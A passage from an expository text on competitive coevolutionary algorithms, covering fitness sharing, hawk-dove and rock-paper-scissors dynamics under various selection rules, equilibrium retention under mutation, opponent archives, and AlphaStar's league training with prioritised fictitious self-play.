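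A host of all ones beats a balanced parasite when the parasite's ones are in play and loses when its zeros are. A host with ones in 50 random positions would match about 25 of the 50 positions in play, so it would usually lose either way. A successful generalist has to match the positions of the parasites' ones and zeros, which is much harder to evolve than a string of all ones.

The experiments tested four combinations of the two remedies. Each host met ten randomly chosen parasites per generation. Among the moderate parasites, those that won half as often as the best one had the most offspring.

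| Parasites | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for every win | Populations cycled and sometimes disengaged | Hosts split into two groups of specialists |
| Rewarded for moderate success | Hosts became generalists | Hosts split at first, then became generalists |

Without either remedy, hosts gathered ones, parasites responded by gathering zeros, and all the hosts then switched to follow them. The parasites won most games and occasionally all of them. Sharing stopped this chase. One group of hosts specialised in ones and the other in zeros, and the parasites settled near an even split, because moving either way would have made them easy for one of the groups to beat. Hosts won about half their games overall, but each host still could not beat half of the opponents it might face. Cartlidge and Bullock call this a mediocre stable state, because a better generalist strategy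 existed that the hosts never found.

Moderate parasites lost often enough that a host could do well without specialising. They also stayed near 50 ones, because generalist hosts quickly punished any drift from that number. When Cartlidge and Bullock combined the remedies, specialists appeared first and then gave way to generalists. Their paper shows typical runs for each combination but not how often each outcome occurred, so it is better evidence of what sharing can do than of how often it does so. They also cite earlier work by Juillé and Pollack on the majority task for rings of cells, where resource sharing was not enough and the parasites still had to be made less severe.

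The specialists arise partly because of the game. Sharing keeps the separate abilities alive and still favours a host that combines them. In the four-host example, a new host E that beat all three parasites would score 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, while every other host would score 1/2. But in the matching game, a specialist that starts to become a generalist gets worse at what it already does before it gets better at anything else. How much the specialists matter depends on what the designer wants. Two complementary groups may be fine for someone who can use the whole population, but not for someone who needs one agent that copes with everything.

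### When the answer is a mixture

In some games no single strategy is best, and the solution is to mix strategies in definite proportions, such as a third each of rock, paper and scissors. Game theorists call a mixture a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others stay as they are. Finding one through evolution is an inverse problem, because the designer has to choose rewards for individuals so that their competition leads the population to a chosen state. Both competitive and similarity-based sharing can fail at this. In variable-sum games, where the players' combined payoff depends on what they do, populations may cycle, fluctuate chaotically or settle on proportions that game theory gives no reason to prefer.

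A game with two types, hawks and doves, shows how this happens. Two hawks fight and get 0 each. A hawk that meets a dove gets 5 and the dove gets 1. Two doves get 2 each. If a share p of a large population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: 5(1 − p)
dove: p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

These are equal at p = 3/4, so the equilibrium has 75% hawks. Competitive sharing can be applied to payoffs other than wins and losses by giving each opponent one point and dividing it among the agents in proportion to the payoffs they earn against it. At 75% hawks, an agent earns 0.25 on average against a hawk and 4.25 against a dove, so sharing makes a unit of payoff from a hawk worth 17 times as much as a unit from a dove. Only doves earn anything from hawks, so doves have a shared score of 3.12, against 0.29 for hawks, and the doves spread. The scores become equal at 37.5% hawks, half the equilibrium share.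 In that population a hawk's average payoff is 3.125 and a dove's is only 1.625, so any dove would do better as a hawk.

Similarity-based sharing misses the equilibrium in a different way. If it divides each agent's payoff by the number of agents of the same type, hawks and doves score equally when about 59% of the population are hawks. This division pushes the population towards equal numbers of each type, so the method reaches the equilibrium exactly only if the equilibrium has equal numbers of each.

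Competitive sharing causes less difficulty in constant-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. At an equilibrium mixture, all the types present earn the same average payoff, so in a constant-sum game they also give away the same average. Sharing then divides every payoff by the same amount, so the scores stay equal and the mixture remains a resting point. At 75% hawks, a hawk and a dove also earn the same, but the dove gives away far more, so sharing disturbs their balance.

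A resting point helps only if the population reaches it. Take rock-paper-scissors, with one point for each beaten opponent and nothing for draws. A rock player's shared score is the proportion of scissors divided by the proportion of rock. If offspring are proportional to score and replace the whole population, the next generation's proportion of rock equals the current proportion of scissors. Likewise, the next proportion of paper equals the current proportion of rock, and the next proportion of scissors equals the current proportion of paper. A population of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors therefore returns to its starting point every three generations and never approaches a third of each. If only a random half of the population is replaced each time, the same scores do lead to a third of each.

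A population can also miss its equilibrium because of the selection rule rather than the scoring. In *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005) found similar failures in variable-sum games under several common selection rules. An algorithm may also find an equilibrium and then lose it. Benford and Lehre have developed a method for proving when a coevolutionary algorithm will reliably keep one.

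This is only a weak objection to using sharing for Nim, three-dimensional tic-tac-toe or Go. In those games both players see the whole position and nothing depends on chance, so one fixed strategy can be optimal and no exact mixture is needed. The objection matters more in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. A poker player who bluffs at the wrong rate is exploitable, and a population that settles on the wrong share of bluffers gives the designer the wrong rate. It matters most if the payoffs are variable-sum and the designer reads the final proportions as the answer. Ficici and colleagues raise the same concern about using coevolution to model other systems, because details of selection that seem unimportant can change the model's behavior. A biologist who simulated hawks and doves with competitive sharing would predict half as many hawks as the payoffs imply.

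## How scores become offspring

Fitness sharing moved the hawk-and-dove population away from its equilibrium by changing the scores. A selection rule can also move a population away from equilibrium without changing any scores. The simplest rule gives each agent offspring in proportion to its fitness. Evolutionary game theory uses this rule, so it is a natural baseline for the others.

### Offspring in proportion to fitness

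Let x be the share of some type in the population, f its fitness and m the mean fitness of all agents. After one generation of proportional selection, the type's share is

x′ = x · f / m

If generations are short and each one changes the shares only slightly, the process follows the replicator equation,

dx/dt = x · (f − m)

A type's share of the population grows if it scores above the mean and shrinks if it scores below. A type with no members stays at zero, because neither formula includes mutation.

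In the rock-paper-scissors population with half its agents on rock, rock scored 0, paper +0.25 and scissors −0.25. An agent cannot have a negative number of offspring, so we define fitness as 2 plus the payoff, which makes mean fitness 2.

| Move | Share | Fitness | Share after one generation | Payoff against the new mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 50% | 2.00 | 50% | −0.0625 |
| Paper | 25% | 2.25 | 28.125% | +0.28125 |
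| Scissors | 25% | 1.75 | 21.875% | −0.21875 |

Paper had the highest score and became more common, while scissors had the lowest and became less common. The mean payoff was 0 both before and after this step, because every point one agent wins in this game is a point another agent loses.

### Fisher's theorem

In the example, mean fitness stays constant even though fitness varies. This seems to conflict with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. According to the theorem, fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance. Since variance is never negative, this seems to imply that mean fitness never falls.

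Gandon and Day (2009), in *Evolutionary Epidemiology and the Dynamics of Adaptation*, resolve the conflict with a reading of the theorem that George Price published in 1972. On this reading, Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that selection causes while the environment stays fixed. The environment here means everything outside an agent that affects its fitness, including the other agents. The full change in the mean splits into the same two parts as in the game of cooperators and defectors:

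- selection part = the new population scored in the old environment, minus the old population scored in the old environment
- environment part = the new population scored in the new environment, minus the new population scored in the old environment

The selection part of the example is the mean payoff of the new shares against the old mix of half rock. Rock still gets 0, so the mean is 0.28125 × 0.25 − 0.21875 × 0.25 = +0.015625. This equals the variance in payoff, 0.03125, divided by the mean fitness of 2, which is the form Fisher's result takes for one generation of proportional selection. The environment part comes from the change in opponents. Rock players each lost 0.0625 because they now meet more paper and fewer scissors, while paper and scissors players each gained 0.03125. Rock players make up half the population, so the average changes by −0.015625, which cancels the gain from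 selection.

Fisher's theorem therefore fails only as a claim about the total change in mean fitness. When fitness is fixed, none of the change comes from the environment, and mean fitness rises at the rate the theorem gives. Drossel (2001), in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, calls the assumption that fitness depends on the genotype alone "generally not correct", since the composition of the population, other species and the climate all matter. She accepts it as a good approximation over short periods, or in a laboratory that holds conditions constant for many generations. A competitive coevolutionary algorithm cannot hold conditions constant, because it also evolves the opponents.

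Gandon and Day applied the partition to a mathematical model of hosts and parasites, with the growth rate of infections as the parasites' fitness. Selection among parasite strains raises their mean fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. But as the parasites spread, fewer uninfected hosts remain, which lowers every strain's fitness. Once the number of infections stops growing, mean parasite fitness is zero by definition, however good the strains have become at infecting hosts. Their model also has a third part for mutation, which usually lowers mean fitness. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if one copy in 100 switched to a random move, mutation would cancel a hundredth of the gain from selection.

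Biologists call this pattern, in which constant adaptation brings no gain in fitness, the Red Queen effect, after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in place. It occurs whether or not the population is improving, so a flat mean score doesn't show which is happening. In the game where the higher number wins, suppose that half the population are 7s and half are 6s. The 7s score +0.5 and the 6s −0.5. With the same baseline of 2, the next generation has 62.5% 7s. The selection part is +0.125 and the environment part is −0.125, so the mean payoff is still 0, although the average agent is now better at the game.

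### Cycles

Applying the same rule for another generation gives 48.4% rock, 32.1% paper and 19.5% scissors. Paper keeps spreading until it is so common that scissors do best. Scissors then spread until rock does best, and rock spreads until paper does. Coevolution researchers call this cycling, because the strategies displace one another in a loop without lasting improvement.

The loop also gets wider. To see this, multiply the three shares together. The product is largest, about 0.0370, when each share is a third, and it is zero when a type is missing. In the example it goes from 0.0313 to 0.0308 to 0.0303. Each generation multiplies it by

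(2 + a)(2 + b)(2 + c) / 8

where a, b and c are the payoffs of the three moves. In rock-paper-scissors these always add up to zero. Three positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so the multiplier is below 1 unless all three payoffs are zero. The population therefore moves away from the equilibrium in every generation, unless it starts exactly there.

The baseline affects how fast this happens. Near the equilibrium, with a baseline of 2, a loop takes about 22 generations and ends roughly two and a half times as far out as it began. With a baseline of 10, a loop takes about 109 generations and ends about a fifth further out. As the steps become very small, the product stops changing and the population follows a closed loop. *Disc Game Dynamics* generalizes this to symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players have the same options and one's gain is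 the other's loss. If such a game has an equilibrium that includes every type, a population following the replicator equation stays at a constant distance from it (by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), while one with separate generations moves away.

A finite population cannot spiral outwards indefinitely, because eventually one type becomes so rare that its last members leave no offspring. If scissors disappear, nothing beats paper and paper takes over. When selection keeps only the best half of the starting mix, it keeps all the paper players and half the rock players, so the next generation is half paper and half rock, and the one after is all paper.

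Averaging offers a partial remedy. Over one closed loop, the average share of each move is exactly a third, even though the population is never at that mix. A programmer who has saved every generation can compute the average afterwards. In a zero-sum game, no fixed strategy earns a positive payoff on average against the whole of a long trajectory, but that guarantee does not extend to the population at any one moment, and the generation in which the run happens to stop may be mostly rock. (Keeping past agents as opponents can also reduce cycling.)

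### When selection amounts to optimisation

The game with 6s and 7s and rock-paper-scissors have the same flat mean payoff, but selection produces progress in only one of them. *Disc Game Dynamics* explains the difference by whether ratings can account for the results. A game is perfectly transitive if every agent x has a rating r(x) such that its payoff against y is r(x) − r(y). An agent's average payoff is then its own rating minus the population's mean rating. Changing the opponents therefore shifts every agent's score by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

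Under the replicator equation, each type's share in a perfectly transitive game is proportional to its starting share times e^(r·t), where r is the type's rating and t is time. The mean rating rises at a rate equal to the variance in ratings, so Fisher's theorem holds for the rating even though the mean payoff stays at zero. It makes sense here to say that selection optimises the rating, because a designer who knew the ratings could have used them as a fixed fitness function and obtained the same evolution.

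There is a quick way to see that rock-paper-scissors has no ratings. Add the payoffs of paper against rock, rock against scissors and scissors against paper. With ratings the sum would be

(r_paper − r_rock) + (r_rock − r_scissors) + (r_scissors − r_paper) = 0

but the real sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A non-zero total around any loop of agents rules out perfect transitivity.

Most games lie between these extremes. Suppose that rock players are more skilful, so their payoff against the other moves rises by 0.5 and their opponents' payoff falls by 0.5. Rock now beats scissors by 1.5 and loses to paper by only 0.5. At equilibrium, rock's share stays at a third, while paper's rises to a half and scissors' falls to a sixth, so the bonus for rock benefits paper. The population still cycles around this mix. If the bonus exceeds 1, rock beats both other moves and takes over.

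*Disc Game Dynamics* turns this contrast into a general test. It places each agent at a point on a plane, so that the size of the payoff between two agents is twice the area of the triangle their points make with the origin. An agent beats those up to half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to those up to half a turn clockwise. Rock, paper and scissors become three points spaced evenly around the origin. This contest is called the disc game, and essentially any symmetric zero-sum game is a sum of disc games on several planes. If the origin is inside the smallest convex shape containing all the points, an equilibrium that includes every type exists, and the population circles it under the replicator equation. With a finite list of types, if no such equilibrium exists, at least one type is dominated and dies out. For example, without scissors, rock and paper are two points on a line that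 misses the origin, and rock dies out.

When the population circles, it does not optimise any continuous function of its make-up. It returns arbitrarily close to its starting mix again and again, so any continuous measure of that mix, such as one of complexity or specialisation, must also return close to its starting value and cannot rise steadily throughout the run. For the same reason, the measure cannot fluctuate while its lower limit keeps rising. A discontinuous function, such as one that records the time since the start, can keep rising, but it would give very different values to almost identical populations.

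These results rule out a hidden objective for a large class of symmetric zero-sum games, but only under the continuous replicator equation, with no mutation and no loss of rare types by chance. Agents in a run of an actual algorithm may still improve for a long time, because mutation can introduce agents that beat every existing type.

### Hawks and doves under other selection rules

Rock-paper-scissors has no mixture that attracts the population, so cycling there is partly a result of the game. Hawk-Dove is a better game for testing the selection rule, because proportional selection does find its equilibrium. Ficici and colleagues used a version in which two hawks get −25 each, a hawk gets 50 against a dove and the dove gets 0, and two doves get 15 each. If a share h of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

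hawk: 50 − 75h
dove: 15 − 15h

Hawks and doves have equal average payoffs at h = 7/12, or 58.3% hawks. Hawks do better below that share and doves do better above it. This mixture is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a few invaders cannot displace it.

In a population with 55% hawks, hawks average a payoff of 8.75 and doves 6.75. With a baseline of 25 added to each payoff, proportional selection gives 56.5% hawks in the next generation, then 57.3%, then 57.8%. Each step closes nearly half the remaining gap to the equilibrium. The steps shrink because the difference in payoff shrinks as the population gets closer.

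Truncation selection replaces the lowest-scoring part of the population with copies of the highest-scoring part. Suppose it replaces the worst half with copies of the best half. In this population, 55% of the agents are hawks and all of them outscore every dove, so the best half is all hawks. The next generation is therefore 100% hawks, and every agent gets −25. A single dove would get 0 and be the fittest agent in the population, but no doves are left to reproduce.

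The selection part of the partition is positive for this step, because the all-hawk population averages 8.75 against the old mix, compared with 7.85 before. The environment part is −33.75. The rule worked just as it would with a fixed measure of quality, yet it left the population with the worst average payoff possible in the game.

Weaker truncation has other effects. Write k for the share of the population that the rule replaces. For almost every starting mix, the outcome is as follows:

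- If k is below 1/3, the population ends in a two-step cycle. With k = 10%, it goes from 55% hawks to 65% and back to 55%, with the equilibrium in between. A run that starts at 57% alternates between 57% and 67%, so the result depends on the starting mix.
- If k is between 1/3 and 5/12, the shares vary chaotically. With k = 38%, a population that starts at 55% hawks has 94% after nine generations, and one that starts at 55.1% has 24.8%.
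- If k is between 5/12 and 1/2, the population ends up all hawks.

The limit is 5/12 because doves make up that share of the population at equilibrium. When hawks are slightly rarer than at equilibrium, doves make up slightly more than 5/12 of the agents and have the lower scores, so a rule that replaces a larger share than the doves' deletes them all. The chaos arises because the higher-scoring type sometimes makes up less than k of the population. The rule then copies every member of that type, which doubles its share and any small difference between two runs.

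Weak truncation at least keeps the population near the equilibrium, because the two-step cycle never moves further than k from it. The outcome also depends on how the rule replaces the individuals it deletes. When it deletes the worst fifth, the population settles into a two-step cycle if copies of the best fifth replace them, but the shares vary chaotically if all the survivors reproduce equally to fill the gaps.

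The following table compares the rules over three generations, each starting from 55% hawks with identical payoffs.

| Selection rule | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, baseline 25 | 56.5% | 57.3% | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| Truncation, k = 10% | 65% | 55% | 65% | Two-step cycle |
| Truncation, k = 38% | 93% | 86% | 72% | Chaos |
| Truncation, k = 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | All hawks |
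| Ranking, better type gets double weight | 71% | 55% | 71% | Two-step cycle |
| Tournament of two | 79.8% | 63.6% | 40.5% | Irregular |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.05 | 57.5% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.2 | 64.6% | 46.3% | 78.5% | Keeps swinging |

Linear ranking sorts the agents by fitness and gives them offspring according to their position. If agents with equal scores share a position, the better type gets a weight of 2 and the worse type 1. The ratio of hawks to doves then doubles whenever hawks are too rare and halves whenever they are too common, which produces the two-step cycle in the table. If the program instead breaks ties at random, each agent gets its own rank and the weights run from 0 to 2. The shares of hawks and doves then follow the same irregular path as in a tournament of two, which draws two agents at random and copies the fitter one. Published descriptions of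 an algorithm may well omit how it handles ties.

Boltzmann selection gives each agent a weight of e^(β·payoff), where β sets the selection pressure. Each generation, it multiplies the ratio of hawks to doves by e^(β·(35 − 60h)), so the adjustment shrinks near the equilibrium, as it does under proportional selection. If β is too large, the population overshoots the equilibrium and ends up farther from it than it started. In this game the limit is β ≈ 0.137, at which a lead of five points nearly doubles an agent's weight. Ficici and colleagues found that Boltzmann selection was the only alternative to proportional selection that could reach an equilibrium with more than one type, and then only at low enough pressure. At higher pressures they saw limit cycles, which are loops that attract nearby populations, or chaos. Tournament selection, linear ranking and every version of truncation they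 tested failed at any pressure.

The common cause is that ranking, tournaments and truncation use only the order of the scores. Hawks' lead of 2 points at 55% has the same effect as their lead of 29 points at 10%. Since the order reverses at the equilibrium mix, these rules push the population past it with about the same force from either side. This does little harm when fitness is fixed, because the best type stays the best and, without mutation or chance losses, every rule in the table would eventually fill the population with it. Rules based on order are popular partly because they still work when scores are close together or on an awkward scale, and a programmer may choose one for that reason alone.

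The final population in Hawk-Dove thus depends on decisions that are not meant to favor either type. Replacing half of each generation eliminates doves, while replacing a tenth keeps both types. A programmer who chooses half probably wants faster progress. The payoffs make selection depend on the population, but they do not alone determine which types survive, so a report that gives only the game and the scoring omits part of what shaped the result.

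These calculations assume an infinite population, no mutation, no random error in the payoffs and encounters with each type in proportion to its share, so the failures cannot come from small samples or chance. Relaxing the assumptions does not remove the failures either. For example, if one copy in 100 switched type at random, doves would reappear in the all-hawk population. They would roughly double each generation, because every member of a rare type with the best score is selected to reproduce. Hawks would eventually do better again, and the rule could then wipe out nearly all the doves.

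### A fixed pass mark

Truncation can also use a fixed payoff threshold. *Linear Programming for Computing Equilibria Under Truncation Selection and Designing Defensive Strategies* (2025) studies a rule that deletes every agent whose average payoff is below the threshold, however many that is, and lets the rest reproduce equally. Its Hawk-Dove game has slightly different payoffs. A hawk gets −25 against a hawk and 45 against a dove, while a dove gets 5 against a hawk and 15 against a dove. If a share h of the population are hawks, hawks average 45 − 70h and doves average 15 − 10h, so the equilibrium is 50% hawks.

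At a threshold of 0, both types pass whenever hawks make up 64.3% of the population or less. A population that starts with 10% or 60% hawks keeps that share, because agents get no extra offspring for exceeding the threshold. At 65% hawks, every hawk fails and the next generation is all doves. At a threshold of 12, both types pass only if hawks make up 30% or less, which is below the equilibrium share, and every population with more hawks than that dies out within two generations.

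The run therefore ends somewhere in a range of mixtures, which the study calls the safe space, and the starting population determines where. In simulations with thresholds from −40 to 15 and 128 random starting mixes per threshold, the upper edge of the range followed two straight lines that meet at a threshold of 10, the payoff that both types earn at equilibrium. The study found the ranges by linear programming, a method for solving problems with linear constraints. In games with three or more types, the calculation must be repeated for every combination of survivors, because losing a type leaves a smaller game with its own safe space. The study concludes that populations under this rule generally do not converge to a Nash equilibrium.

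The study also shows how much population size matters. Earlier simulations of the same game by other researchers had given different results because they used small populations and random payoffs. In a rerun of those simulations, only populations above about 10,000 came close to the calculated ranges. Random payoffs favour different types at different thresholds. When the threshold is very high, the type whose payoffs vary more is more likely to survive, because only an unusually lucky score can pass. Under a strict enough rule, a small population therefore tends to keep types with highly variable payoffs, whatever their average payoff.

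### Keeping an equilibrium once found

An equilibrium may also consist of a single strategy for each side. It is strict if any player who deviates alone scores lower. The selection rule causes less trouble here, because the equilibrium strategy keeps the highest score as long as most opponents play theirs. Mutation can still disrupt the equilibrium. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, worked out how much mutation a given selection rule can tolerate in two finite populations, such as hosts and parasites.

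Their algorithms repeatedly select one parent from each population, copy both and mutate the copies. The probability that mutation leaves both copies unchanged is q, so a higher q means weaker mutation. A pair of agents, one from each population, is at the equilibrium if both play the equilibrium strategy. An algorithm is stable for a share γ if, once at least that share of pairs is at the equilibrium, the share very probably stays at or above γ for a number of generations that grows exponentially with population size.

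The main limit depends on the number of candidates and on mutation. Suppose the rule picks each parent from k random candidates. Even if the rule always picks a rare equilibrium strategy when it appears, that strategy's share grows by a factor of at most k in each population, so the share of equilibrium pairs grows by a factor of at most k². Mutation then leaves a fraction q of those pairs intact. If q·k² is below 1, the share of equilibrium pairs shrinks in every generation.

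This excludes some common settings. Mutation often flips an average of one bit per string. On long strings, both copies then survive unchanged about 13.5% of the time, so q is about 13.5%. With two candidates, q must be at least 25%, so the algorithm would find the equilibrium and then lose it. With three candidates, the minimum is 11%, so the algorithm could keep the equilibrium but isn't guaranteed to.

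Guarantees depend on the details of the rule. One algorithm that they studied draws two pairs and keeps the first if each of its members does at least as well as its counterpart would against the same opponent. Otherwise it keeps the second. For games with a single strict equilibrium, it is stable if

q > 1 / (3√γ − 2γ)²

The right-hand side is lowest, at 79%, when γ is 9/16. In the worst case, the programmer can allow only about one flipped bit for every eight or nine strings. Benford and Lehre also constructed games in which any smaller q fails, so the bound cannot be improved for this class of games as a whole. In zero-sum games, a tournament rule that draws ten candidates and scores each by its worst result against ten opponents tolerates more mutation. It keeps a tenth of all pairs at the equilibrium if q is above 24%, or about 0.7 flipped bits per string.

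The experiments tested both algorithms on three zero-sum games with known equilibria, using populations of 10,000 and 25 runs per setting. In every case, the boundary between runs that kept the equilibrium and runs that lost it lay between the proven limits, though its position varied by game. Each run lasted 400,000 payoff evaluations, at most a few dozen generations at that population size. The experiments can therefore confirm that strong mutation destroys an equilibrium quickly, but only the proof supports the claim that an equilibrium can last for a very long time.

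Designers may not always need to tune the mutation rate by hand. Benford and Lehre cite an experiment in which the mutation rate evolved along with the agents and settled just below the level at which the population would start to lose its solution, a level the designers had not supplied.

The theory does not cover the mixtures in Hawk-Dove or rock-paper-scissors. At a mixed equilibrium every type present earns the same payoff, so no type has the clear lead that a strict equilibrium guarantees. The theory also does not show that an algorithm will find the equilibrium, which needs a separate analysis. Its general guarantees do not extend to very small starting shares. Some observed populations held on to an equilibrium from a tiny starting share, but whether an algorithm can be designed to do so in every game of a broad class is an open question.

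## Choosing opponents with archives and leagues

A population can lose a good strategy to mutation or because no current opponent tests for it. Suppose every host can beat parasite 3, and then parasite 3 dies out. From then on, a mutation that destroys this ability doesn't reduce its carrier's fitness. If one copy in 100 loses the ability each generation, 37% of the hosts still have it after 100 generations and fewer than 1% after 500. Coevolution researchers call this forgetting. If parasite 3 reappears, the hosts have to evolve the ability again.

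Forgetting happens because the run alone determines which opponents agents face. Designers can regain some control by choosing who meets whom, keeping past agents as opponents, or training some agents solely to find weaknesses in others.

### Opponents from the current population

In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved programs that steer simulated vehicles in a two-player game of tag. One vehicle is "it" and chases the other, and the roles swap after every tag. A game lasts 25 steps, and a program's score is the share of steps in which it is not "it". Reynolds also listed the pairing schemes that he and others had used, with the number of matches each needs for a population of n.

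| Scheme | Matches | Matches for 1,000 agents | Opponents per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone plays everyone | n(n − 1)/2 | 499,500 | 999 |
| Each agent plays k others | nk | 6,000 if k = 6 | 6 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 999 | About 10 for the winner |
| Each agent plays the latest champion | n | 1,000 | 1 |
| Agents play in pairs | n/2 | 500 | 1 |

Reynolds scored each program by playing four games against each of six random opponents. Those 24 games took 7 to 12 seconds on his computers, so scoring 1,000 programs took two to three hours. At the same speed, playing every program against every other would have taken 7 to 12 days. A knockout tournament needs far fewer matches, but half the agents play only one, and an agent that meets the eventual winner in the first round gets the lowest score however good it is.

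A score from six random opponents is noisy, and it goes out of date. Reynolds's algorithm replaced one program at a time, and each program kept the score it earned when it was new. A score of 50% meant average ability at that moment, but the average changed with the population. To stop lucky or outdated programs from taking over, Reynolds had the algorithm choose half of its removals at random. Even the best program therefore risked removal, and a winning strategy could last only if its new copies also scored well.

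Playing only the latest champion takes little compute and gives every agent a strong opponent, but the score then measures success against a single strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, this makes the champions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back.

### Opponents from the past

An archive, a stored set of past agents, gives the designer opponents that can't change or die out. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame saves the best individual of each generation and scores current agents against both current opponents and a random sample of the saved ones. Sampling limits the computation, but it also weakens the archive's protection as the archive grows. With 500 saved champions and a sample of ten, each champion has a 2% chance of being drawn.

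Fictitious play, an older idea from game theory, shows what storing everything can achieve. Each player chooses the best reply to the average of all the opponent's past choices. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock has a bonus, the equilibrium is one third rock, one half paper and one sixth scissors. The process starts with one rock player, and each new player uses whichever move scores best against the opponents in use. If two moves tie, the new player uses the one that was not added last. After 60 players, the counts are as follows.

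| Opponents for each new player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest champion only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All earlier champions | 21 | 29 | 10 |
| Equilibrium | 20 | 30 | 10 |

Training against only the latest champion cycles through the moves in equal steps, whatever the payoffs. Training against all the earlier champions brings the archive's mix of moves close to the equilibrium, but each new player still plays one fixed move, which another move beats. A designer who wants the equilibrium therefore has to use the whole archive, for instance by drawing a stored player at random for every game.

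Policy-space response oracles, a related method, reaches the equilibrium with fewer players. It calculates the equilibrium among the stored players and trains the next player against that mixture, instead of treating them all equally. Starting from rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is all paper, so the next player is scissors. Once all three moves are stored, the calculation gives the exact equilibrium. But the method needs a table of payoffs between every pair of stored players, which for 900 players means about 400,000 pairings.

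### Archives that guarantee progress

An archive can prevent a loss only if it keeps the right agents, and which ones those are depends on the solution concept, a formal statement of which agents or mixtures of agents count as solutions. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) imagined an algorithm that stores everything it discovers and periodically reports the best solution so far, and asked whether each reported solution would be at least as good as the previous one. Nash equilibrium guarantees this, but the solution concept that conventional coevolution uses does not.

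For example, suppose the algorithm reports the agent with the highest average score against all the agents found so far. If it has found rock and paper, it reports paper. If it then finds two scissors players that differ only trivially, rock has the highest average, so the algorithm replaces paper with rock, which paper beats, even though it has lost no information. The equilibrium among the four agents is a third each of rock, paper and scissors, and no agent in the archive beats that mixture on average.

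Researchers have built archives for several solution concepts, and each keeps different agents.

*Nash Memory* stores the strategies in the current equilibrium mixture and a reserve of strategies that have dropped out of it. When a newcomer beats the mixture, the method computes a new mixture from both sets and the newcomer. It keeps the reserve because a discarded strategy can become useful again. If the archive holds rock and then finds paper, the mixture becomes all paper and rock goes into the reserve. When scissors arrive, rock returns and the new mixture plays each move a third of the time. If the reserve had no room, the archive would have lost rock and switched to all scissors, and a later rock player would have restarted the loop. Limiting the reserve's size therefore weakens the guarantee against such loops.

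For problems with hosts and parasites, the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) searches for every host that no other host dominates. One host dominates another if it beats every parasite that the other beats and at least one more. In the example from fitness sharing, host A beat parasites 1 and 2 and host D beat only parasite 3. IPCA keeps both hosts, plus parasites that show why each belongs in the archive, such as 1 and 3. It discards a host when another dominates it, but never discards an accepted parasite. This prevents the archive from losing a test, but testing new hosts takes steadily more computation.

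*MaxSolve* looks for hosts that beat the most parasites. It keeps a fixed number of them, and only the parasites that at least one kept host beats. With room for one host, it would keep A with parasites 1 and 2 and discard D and parasite 3. Suppose a new host, F, then arrives with three new parasites that it beats, but F cannot beat parasites 1 and 2. F replaces A, and the archive discards parasites 1 and 2. The best host's number of wins rises from two to three, as the method guarantees, but the archive loses the ability to beat parasites 1 and 2. This solution concept therefore does not suit a designer who wants to keep every ability.

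### AlphaStar's league

All these archives store agents but do not train them. AlphaStar, a 2019 DeepMind system, used a league, a managed pool of current and frozen agents with rules for who trains against whom. It played StarCraft II, a two-player computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only what their own units can see. Each player controls one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which play very differently. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain that many of the game's strategies beat each other in loops, so an agent trained only against itself may cycle through them indefinitely.

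Each agent started as a neural network trained to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. The league then trained 12 agents at once for 44 days, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. From time to time the system added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a permanent opponent, and by the end it had created almost 900 of these copies.

| Agent | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins the league | Reset to the imitation network |
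|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen players, 15% frozen main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, or older versions of them while it is losing badly | After it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always |
| League exploiter | All frozen players | After it beats every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

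If a main agent still knows how to beat every old opponent and no exploiter is strong, the 15% goes to games against current main agents instead. The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to be good at StarCraft. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the exploiters' purpose as exposing the main agents' flaws rather than winning as many games as possible. A main exploiter only needs a trick that works against one agent, even if it fails against everyone else, because the exploiter's frozen copies force the main agent to learn a defence. The reset lets the exploiter look for a different trick instead of refining the last one.

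### Prioritised fictitious self-play

Vinyals and colleagues found that playing equally often against all frozen players wasted many games on opponents that the agent already beat almost every time. Their alternative, prioritised fictitious self-play, chooses opponents by how hard they are for the agent. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the chance of drawing B is

f(x) / (the sum of f over all candidate opponents)

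The designer chooses the function f. For most games it is

f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. For an agent that beats three frozen players 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, setting p = 2 gives weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. These add up to 1.07, so the agent meets the three opponents in 0.9%, 23.4% and 75.7% of its games.

| How the designer weights opponents | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | 50% | 10% |
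|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| (1 − x)² | 0.9% | 23.4% | 75.7% |
| x(1 − x) | 20.9% | 58.1% | 20.9% |

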